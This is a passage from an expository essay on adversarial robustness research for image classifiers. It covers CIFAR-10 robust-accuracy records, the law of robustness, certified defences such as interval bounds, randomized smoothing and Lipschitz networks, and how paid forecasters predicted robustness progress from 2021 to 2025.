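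Later records used generated images alone. RobustBench lists 66.10% for a 2021 follow-up, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which used 100 million of them. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same network design and only 50 million images. The number of images therefore cannot explain the gain, which Wang and colleagues credit to better generators in their title. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng and colleagues also used 50 million generated images but redesigned the network, raising the record by 0.38 points to 71.07%.

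Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) examined the same ingredients in 320 networks of their own in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They fitted a model that predicted a network's robust accuracy from its training recipe, and the most informative inputs were generated data, the loss and the number of parameters. The choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference without generated images. Adding generated images made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

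The success of generated images complicates Schmidt and colleagues' explanation. Their bound applies to every possible learning method, including one that first trains a generator and then learns from its output. A generator trained on 50,000 photographs adds no new photographs, yet it helped raise accuracy under attack from 57% to 71%, so the size of CIFAR-10 cannot be why earlier networks reached only 47% or 57%. This does not refute the bound, because real images may be less noisy than the model assumes, and a generator's design may supply the built-in knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues mentioned. Training on more images helped a great deal, as they had suggested, but the images did not have to contain new information about the world.

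### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offered a reason why larger networks help. Their theorem is about smoothness, which they measure by the Lipschitz constant. This constant is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If it is small, a small change to an image can change the network's output only slightly.

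Consider a network with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, whose labels contain some randomness with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the network's average squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin γ, so that it has fitted part of the noise. Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

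Fitting the labels at all takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow, takes about $nd$.

In their proof, Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions (such as points spread evenly over a sphere) which means that a smooth function takes almost the same value almost everywhere. Any single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore has a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ of matching a random mix of +1 and −1 labels. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which means that $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

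Applying the law to real images requires choosing $d$. The effective dimension is probably much smaller than the number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. For MNIST, with 60,000 images, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is somewhat high, but much closer than the 10,000 or so that the older rule of one parameter per example suggests.

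For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger photographs, they estimated that good robust networks would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$, and they raised the "tantalizing possibility" that robust ImageNet models did not exist simply because networks were too small. They called the whole comparison highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends heavily on the assumed dimension. It implies an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would give $6\times10^{8}$ parameters, a size that networks had already reached. (They warn that such estimates may be too low for their purposes.)

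Even with the right dimension, the law gives only a necessary condition for robustness. It rules out networks that are too small but does not guarantee that large ones will be robust. For example, Bubeck and Sellke build a function with about $nd$ parameters by placing a smooth bump of the right sign on each training example. The function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. But in high dimensions a new example almost always lies outside all the bumps, where the function is zero, so the function cannot classify it. The law also does not predict when networks will become robust, and it applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a trainer can avoid fitting the noise by stopping early, as Gowal and colleagues did.

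On CIFAR-10, networks have exceeded the predicted size since 2020. If every colour value counts as a dimension, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Gowal and colleagues' network had 267 million parameters but reached only 57.14% robust accuracy without outside images. Adding 50 million generated images multiplies $nd$ by a thousand, far above the network's parameter count, yet a network of the same design did much better when trained with them. On MNIST, networks close to the predicted size were already robust when Bubeck and Sellke wrote. It is unclear whether anyone has trained an ImageNet classifier with the estimated $10^{10}$ parameters to resist attacks, so that estimate cannot yet be checked.

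Theorists have since relaxed some of the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and argues that a number of parameters proportional to $n$, without the factor $d$, may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to the losses that classifiers normally use, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for networks with several outputs and for training examples that are not independent. These results change where the condition applies, but it remains a necessary condition.

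### How fast the record rose

| Date | Source | Record | Gain in points | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | | adversarial training with PGD |
| January 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.08% | 9.04 | TRADES loss |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 6.45 | 500,000 unlabelled images |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.87% | 6.34 | larger network, weight averaging |
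| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 0.69 | CutMix |
| 2023 (ICML) | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | 4.13 | 50 million images from a better generator |
| 2023 (BMVC) | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 0.38 | redesigned network |

The table leaves out a few smaller steps that RobustBench lists, such as 54.92% in 2019 for a network first trained on ImageNet and 60.04% in 2020 for a method that also perturbs the weights during training.

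The record rose by 21.8 points (7.3 a year) from the end of 2017 to the end of 2020, but by only 5.2 points (1.7 a year) over the next three years. In log-odds, the second gain was also only about a quarter of the first, so the slowdown is not just a result of approaching 100%. The annual gains from 2018 to 2023 were 0, 15.5, 6.3, 0.7, 0 and 4.5 points, so one year's gain was a poor predictor of the next year's.

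Researchers at the time also misjudged the pace of progress, or at least described it just before it changed. In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues wrote that progress over the previous two years had been slow and that fundamentally new techniques might be needed. The same paper raised the record by six points. Five months later, Rebuffi and colleagues wrote that improvements had "dramatically slowed down", then reported a gain of seven points for networks trained without outside images.

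Progress for those networks did not slow. Their record rose from 44.04% at the end of 2017 to 57.14% at the end of 2020 and 71.07% at the end of 2023, gaining 13.1 points in the first three years and 13.9 in the next three. The outside photographs had pushed the overall record ahead in 2019, and much of the later work on generated images went into catching up with it.

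## Provable robustness since 2017

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small MNIST network on an image of an eight, using 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. A proof of robustness rules out such missed changes, so certified records avoid the measurement errors that spoiled extrapolations in 2018, but they have still been hard to extrapolate.

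Early robustness certificates covered MNIST. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter trained a network whose test error provably stays below 5.8% if no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang guaranteed an error of at most 35% under the same limit for a network with one hidden layer. By 2026 Melis and colleagues had reduced the certified error to 1.47%, which leaves little to forecast on MNIST at that limit, though CIFAR-10 is much further from solved.

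### Bounds computed layer by layer

Interval bound propagation follows the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take under any permitted attack. Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and can move by $r$ in either direction. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ then gives

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each interval.

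Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2$$

The margin $m$ is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the network is right whenever $m$ is positive. Without an attack, $m$ is 0.8. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and this bound is a certificate that the network stays right under any such attack.

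With a budget of 0.25, $h_1$ can fall to 0.5 and $h_2$ can rise to 0.7. The true minimum is 0.3, so no attack succeeds, but the computed limit of −0.2 is too low to prove this. It is this low because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.35$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.85$.

Wong and Kolter's method keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. It replaces the bend in each ReLU with straight lines. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph gives $h_2 \le 0.7(x_1 - x_2 + 0.3)$. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, $h_1$ needs no approximation:

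$$m \;\ge\; (x_1+x_2) - 0.7(x_1-x_2+0.3) \;=\; 0.3x_1 + 1.7x_2 - 0.21 \;\ge\; 0.15$$

This certifies the image where intervals failed. An exact verifier goes further by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the margin is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.3. Otherwise it is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.7. Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially. Current verifiers use linear bounds to rule out most cases early.

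### Training networks that are easy to verify

The first large gains on CIFAR-10 came in May 2018, when Wong, Schmidt and colleagues released *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They used random projections to estimate the linear bounds during training, so that computation grew linearly rather than quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. They raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 20% to 53.89% and reached 21.78% at 8/255.

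They also built cascades, in which each network handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. These scored 63.59% and 29.05%, but the guarantee is weaker than those figures suggest. An attacker can alter an image so that the first network still labels it correctly but can no longer certify it. A later network then labels the image and may get it wrong. The single-network figures are therefore the ones to compare with later work.

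Five months later Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% at 8/255 with plain intervals, the crudest of these bounds. They trained the network on its worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit, and gradually increased the perturbation budget from zero. The method was also fast, taking 3.5 seconds for one pass through the training data on a small MNIST network, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the method of Wong and colleagues.

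*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combined the two approaches in a method called CROWN-IBP, which adds a linear bound to stabilize early training and usually phases it out later. RobustBench lists a network from this paper with a provable accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the proof misses at most 0.4% of the test images on which the network is robust. The network's main weakness is its low clean accuracy of 44.73%.

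Later methods relaxed the training loss to recover some of that accuracy. SABR (2023) computes intervals only for a small box around an attacked image, and MTL-IBP (2024) averages the interval loss with an ordinary adversarial loss. Neither loss is a true upper bound any more, but a verifier checks the finished network, so the certificates remain valid. Melis and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with a term that makes the network imitate an adversarially trained one. SortNet (2022) instead uses an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change.

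| Date | Source or method | Certified at ℓ∞ 2/255 | Certified at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Wong and colleagues, single network | 53.89% | 21.78% |
| October 2018 | Gowal and colleagues | 50.02% | 32.04% |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 32.24% |
| 2021 | intervals with better starting weights | 52.85% | 34.97% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 56.94% | 40.39% |
| 2023 | SABR | 62.84% | 35.13% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 35.44% |
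| 2024 | Mao and colleagues, MTL-IBP retuned | 64.41% | 35.41% |
| June 2026 | Melis and colleagues | 65.08% | 35.84% |

Part of the apparent progress between 2021 and 2024 came from weak baselines. Mao and colleagues found that earlier work had made errors in batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, and had tuned the training settings too little. They fixed both problems and retrained every method on the same seven-layer network. MTL-IBP's lead over plain intervals shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255 and from 0.47 points to 0.13 at 8/255, so three years of new training losses had added almost nothing at 8/255, the standard budget.

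### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent for each colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

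$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gets the second most common. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance is ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

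Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the classifier gives the top answer on 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up on the other 10%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the split is 99% to 1%, the radius rises to 1.16.

The proof identifies the classifier that would be easiest to attack, given these probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image. A change longer than this distance moves most of the noisy copies across the boundary, so no formula that uses only these probabilities can guarantee robustness to larger changes.

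Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates them by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$.

Because the method assumes nothing about the network, it works on networks too large for layer-by-layer bounds. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. In an image of about 50,000 pixels, a radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. For comparison, the best interval-trained network of 2018 had 6.13% certified accuracy on shrunken ImageNet pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

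The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary networks do badly. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) first removed the noise with a diffusion model. For ImageNet, they used an existing diffusion model with 552 million parameters to clean each noisy copy and an existing classifier with 305 million parameters to label it. The method gave the best certified ℓ2 accuracy at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Smoothing can thus benefit from progress in image models that were not trained for robustness.

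Diffusion models have kept their lead on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster but less accurate. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, within the range of 19% to 37% that Cohen and colleagues' 2019 figures implied. On CIFAR-10 it reports 44.3% at radius 0.75 and 12.5% at radius 2.0.

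### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant $K$, which limits how fast its output can change, gives a certificate directly. For two classes separated by the sign of $f(x)$, the answer cannot change within a radius of $|f(x)|/K$. With more classes and a constant of 1 for the whole list of scores, the difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance, so

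$$R = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A margin of 0.4 gives a certified radius of 0.283, which is just enough for an ℓ2 budget of 72/255 (0.282) but not for 108/255 (0.424). Computing the certificate is deterministic and takes one forward pass.

A small enough $K$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid upper limit on $K$, but 32 layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a product of 21, which makes every certified radius 21 times smaller than with a constant of 1. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so each layer's constant is exactly 1.

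Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare such networks on CIFAR-10, including several whose layers are only nearly orthogonal. All budgets in this table are ℓ2:

| Year | Network | Parameters | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SOC-20 | 27 million | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| 2022 | AOL Large | 136 million | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large | 236 million | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
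| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These budgets are much smaller than the standard ℓ∞ one. A change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255, so the 81.7% in the last row is not comparable with SortNet's 40.39%.

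### Certified accuracy and scale

Larger networks have improved certified accuracy little at ℓ∞ budgets. At 8/255, Wong and colleagues certified 20.75% with a network of about 215,000 parameters, 16.57% with one of 2.5 million, and 21.78%, their best figure, with a third design of 4.2 million. Since 2021 most work on interval training has used the same seven-layer network, and the gains have come from changes to the loss.

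LipNeXt is the clearest attempt to scale up. Earlier designs forced their matrices to be orthogonal through a computationally heavy conversion at each step. Hu and colleagues instead used updates that keep the matrices orthogonal and need at most five extra matrix multiplications each. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They had proved that a convolution applied to one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign. These changes let them train networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet.

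At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the larger network has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of 51 million parameters, but this is well below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019. At a budget of 36/255, the larger network scores 41.2%, and BRONet scores 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated training images. At this budget, then, extra data helped almost as much as using a network more than twenty times larger.

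Hu and colleagues also varied network size on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Widening a 32-layer network from 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with a gain of 1.6 to 2.0 points for every doubling. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers. (Two of their tables give 26.8% and 28.9% for what appears to be the same 128-layer network, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.)

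They did not fit a formula to these results. As a rough extrapolation, certified accuracy would reach 50% at about 2.5 trillion parameters if each doubling keeps adding 1.8 points, or at about 600 billion if the trend is linear in log-odds. Both estimates are hundreds of times larger than the largest network in the experiment and assume no shortage of images. Images are already short on CIFAR-10, where going from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

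Extrapolation over calendar time fails badly at the standard ℓ∞ budget. A straight line drawn in October 2018 through that year's two results, 21.78% and 32.04%, would have reached 100% in the summer of 2021. A forecast of the record staying at 32.04% would have missed the current record by only 8 points. Both 2018 figures were valid, so the error came entirely from assuming that the pace would continue.

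The record at 2/255 has risen by about 0.75 points a year since 2023. At that pace, it would reach Zhang and Sun's theoretical ceiling around 2029. That ceiling probably applies to the 2/255 budget.

### Explanations for the slow progress

One explanation is that the bounds are too loose. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, pointed out that earlier bounds were loose on any network not trained to suit them, and proposed a tighter bound that gave useful guarantees for three networks trained without it. Interval training instead solves the problem by adapting the network to the bound. For the 2018 network at 8/255, intervals alone certify 31.56% and a solver that needs far more computation certifies 32.04%, so looseness in the final check lowers the result by only about half a percentage point.

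The adaptation lowers accuracy, however. Melis and colleagues' certified network labels 53.69% of clean images correctly at this budget, while the adversarially trained network it imitates, which has the same design, labels 73.55% correctly. Training with tighter bounds has often made results worse, although it ought to reduce this drop. The CROWN-IBP paper found that training with linear bounds alone stopped the weights from growing and, at large budgets, shrank them, while certified error rose. Mao and colleagues cite other work for the explanation that jumps and sharp bends in the training loss make it hard to minimise.

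Another explanation is that interval bounds loosen with depth. Suppose each layer turns two values $a$ and $b$ into $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, with no ReLU between layers. Two such layers return the original values, but the computed intervals are twice as wide. After 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. These layers are orthogonal, a property that makes Lipschitz bounds exact but here loosens the interval bounds.

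Researchers have responded by making networks wider instead of deeper, or by using intervals in only part of the network. TAPS, a 2023 method, uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that their errors partly cancel. In Mao and colleagues' re-test, TAPS beat plain intervals by 5.3 points at 2/255, but at 8/255 TAPS scored 35.25% and plain intervals scored 35.28%.

Smoothing is hard to apply to high-dimensional images when the budget is ℓ∞. Cohen and colleagues proved that the region certified by Gaussian noise is exactly an ℓ2 ball, so covering an ℓ∞ budget of ε in $d$ dimensions requires a radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For ε = 8/255, the radius is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the noise on ImageNet must have a standard deviation of 3.2, over three times the full range of a colour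 value.

Cohen and colleagues replied that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 7 × 7 pixels shrinks an ImageNet picture to 32 × 32 and reduces the noise from 3.2 to 0.46, the level CIFAR-10 requires. Higher resolution alone makes the problem no harder, but the classifier still has to distinguish 1,000 classes using the smaller picture. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other budgets. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 12.5% at radius 2.0 also holds for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but is far below what interval training achieves.

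Some images may be inherently hard to certify. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, six networks that Mao and colleagues trained by different methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks had failed independently, almost no image would have failed on all six. The images may be ambiguous, as a theoretical ceiling would suggest, or the networks may share a weakness, since they have the same architecture and all use intervals in training.

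### The gap between certified and empirical accuracy

In May 2018, the best certified accuracy of a single network at 8/255 was 21.78%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had an empirical accuracy of 44.04% by RobustBench's later measurement, 22 points higher. By October, interval training had narrowed this gap to 12 points. In the April 2026 version of RobustBench, the best empirical accuracy was 73.71%, which is 33 points above the certified accuracy of SortNet and 38 points above that of the best interval-trained network.

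The gap is probably smaller at 2/255, but few researchers test their largest networks there. At this easier budget, the RobustBench leader must score between 73.71% and 93.68%, its clean accuracy. Its lead over the certified record of 65.08% is therefore 9 to 29 points.

Most of the gap at 8/255 comes from scale and data. On the seven-layer network that Melis and colleagues used, the gap between adversarial and certified training is 6 points. The other 32 points separate that small adversarially trained network from the RobustBench leader, which is far larger and was trained on 300 million generated images. Certified training of Lipschitz networks can benefit from generated images too. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9% at the ℓ2 budget of 108/255.

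## Paid forecasters' predictions for CIFAR-10, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered money for predictions of the CIFAR-10 robustness record. Steinhardt had co-written two of the 2018 papers on certified robustness. The contest ran on Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities. The contest seems to have produced the only dated, numerical forecasts of robust accuracy that anyone has paid for.

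### The contest

Participants predicted the best published result on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other three measured capabilities:

- MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests with free-form answers;
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level;
- Something Something v2, short video clips in which a model has to recognise the action.

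Two further questions asked how much compute various countries and organisations would use. Each of the six questions had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four dates, with more for the later dates. Entries closed at the end of September 2021. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per question, or $20 per date. Steinhardt later conceded that this might have been too little to make people try hard.

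Platforms like Hypermind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating exactly what they believe. The squared-error rule for yes-or-no questions has this property. If someone believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Lower scores are better, and only the first term depends on $q$, so the best choice is $q=p$. Exaggerating a 60% belief to 90% adds 0.09 to the expected score.

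The rule extends to a quantity such as robust accuracy. One asks a yes-or-no question at every threshold (is the record at most 65%? at most 66%?) and adds up the scores:

$$S = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the stated probability that the record is at most $x$, and $y$ is the actual record. The bracketed 1 equals one when $x$ is at least $y$ and zero otherwise. If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single number, $S$ is the distance between that number and the outcome. Spreading the probability around that number makes $S$ slightly higher if the number is right and much lower if it is wrong.

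### The first results

Steinhardt reviewed the first set of forecasts in July 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, which is a poor result for forecasts meant to be calibrated. The other two results were inside the intervals but towards the edges of their distributions. CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the central forecast.

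The crowd had expected robust accuracy to rise by almost four points in ten months, but it did not rise. The best network in June 2022 was still the one that Rebuffi and colleagues had published in March 2021, with 66.56%. In early 2023, the record passed the expected 70.4% when Wang and colleagues released their network trained on better generated images.

A delay of a few months matters a lot when a question resolves on a fixed date. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the day its question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so MATH would also have fallen short of its forecast if the question had resolved a day earlier.

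### Which leaderboard figure counted

The robustness result depended just as heavily on which RobustBench column counted for the question. The 2021 defence that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack has a "best known" score of only 64.20%.

The 66.6% in Steinhardt's review matches Rebuffi and colleagues' 66.56%, so he evidently didn't count the 71.28%. He was right to exclude it, because a defence that a known attack has beaten doesn't hold the record. But if the question had resolved on the highest AutoAttack score, the answer would have been 71.28%, and the forecast of 70.4% would have been slightly too low instead of almost four points too high. Results on all four benchmarks would then have exceeded their forecasts, and robustness would not have stood out.

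If the contest had used the other leaderboard column and a deadline one day earlier, MATH would have been the only disappointment. The contest's best-known finding therefore depends partly on two chance details of how the questions were resolved, although neither affects what the networks could do.

### The later dates

In August 2023 Steinhardt published a second review, in which he scored only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He called these the two most notable benchmarks, and they were the two for which he had registered his own forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a full scoring of the robustness forecasts after 2022.

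*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay from 2024, fills part of the gap. It compares the crowd's 2021 forecasts for June 2024 with the records at that time:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32% | 87.9% |
| MMLU | 68% | 90.0% |
| Something Something v2 | 83% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 81% | 73.71% |

These figures are second-hand. However, the essay's number for the crowd's 2024 MATH forecast is only one point away from the 31% Steinhardt reported when he announced the results in 2021, so the 81% for CIFAR-10 is probably accurate to within a point or so.

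Neither the essay nor Steinhardt's two reviews give figures for the 2023 and 2025 robustness forecasts, or the width of any interval. A straight line in log-odds through the known forecasts of 70.4% and 81% gives rough estimates of the missing forecasts: 76% for June 2023 and 85% for June 2025.

The table compares these numbers with two mechanical forecasts that anyone could have made in August 2021. One assumes no change, and the other extends a log-odds trend line through 53.08% in January 2019 and 66.56% in March 2021. The records are "best known" scores.

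| 30 June | Crowd | No change | Trend line | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70.4% | 66.56% | 73% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | about 76% (reconstructed) | 66.56% | 78% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 81% | 66.56% | 82% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | about 85% (reconstructed) | 66.56% | 86% | 73.71% |

The crowd's forecasts closely follow the trend line, one to three points below it, so people may have made them by extrapolating the trend. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained that such questions mostly test skill at extrapolating trends. He also noted that participants hardly discussed their reasoning, because they were competing for a fixed pool of money and had nothing to gain from helping each other. As a result, there is little evidence of whether anyone had a specific reason to expect 81%, such as a method they thought would work.

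On all four dates the crowd did no better than a forecast of no change. In 2024 the crowd missed the record by 7.3 points and the no-change forecast missed it by 7.2. The result for 2025 doesn't depend on the choice of column, because the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard was still 75.28% in April 2026, about ten points below the reconstructed forecast.

These four misses are not independent evidence. About half of the 2024 miss already existed in June 2022, when the record was 3.8 points below the forecast. Over the next two years, the crowd expected a gain of 10.6 points and the record rose by 7.1, which is two thirds of the forecast gain and a much larger share than in the first year.

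### The cap on uncertainty

A central estimate that misses by four points can still be reasonable if the forecaster expressed uncertainty. Hypermind's interface made this hard by limiting the standard deviation that participants could enter, and the limit varied between questions for no obvious reason. When Lifland posted his forecasts in 2021, he asked readers to look mainly at the medians because he wanted all of the distributions to be substantially wider.

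Suppose two forecasters both submit a bell curve centred on 70.4%, one with a standard deviation of 2 points and the other with 4. An outcome of 66.6% is at the 3rd percentile of the narrower curve, outside its 90% interval, but at the 17th percentile of the wider one, inside its interval. Under the scoring formula above, the first forecaster gets 2.7 and the second 2.3, so a cap at 2 points would have penalised the second forecaster for being appropriately uncertain.

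Steinhardt found that the outcome fell inside the crowd's 90% interval, so the crowd's real distribution must have been wider than the narrower curve. If it was roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation was at least 2.3 points. Without the cap, the distribution would presumably have been even wider and the CIFAR-10 result even less surprising.

The cap is a weaker excuse for the other misses. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast made with a tool that had no such limits. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

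Another possibility is that the Hypermind crowd was not very good at these questions. In the second review, the MMLU result for June 2023 was again far outside the crowd's forecast distribution, even though forecasters had been able to update in the summer of 2022. Forecasts on Metaculus, another public forecasting site, did clearly better on MMLU. Lifland had predicted slower progress than the crowd on every benchmark, which was a mistake on MATH and MMLU but in the right direction on CIFAR-10.

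### Do safety properties progress more slowly?

Steinhardt found the 2022 results somewhat worrying. Capabilities had advanced faster than forecasters expected and robustness more slowly, and he took this as a sign that safety properties in general were lagging behind. Others interested in AI risk have since cited the contest to make the same point.

From August 2021 to June 2022, the MMLU record rose by almost 18 points, while the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not rise. By 2024, results on MATH and MMLU had exceeded the forecasts for that year by 56 and 22 points, while robust accuracy was seven points below its forecast.

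But one benchmark is very little to generalise from. If one of the four benchmarks had to be the odd one out, there was a one-in-four chance of it being the robustness benchmark. Robust accuracy on small photographs is also a narrow proxy for "safety properties", and the contest had no other safety measure to compare it with.

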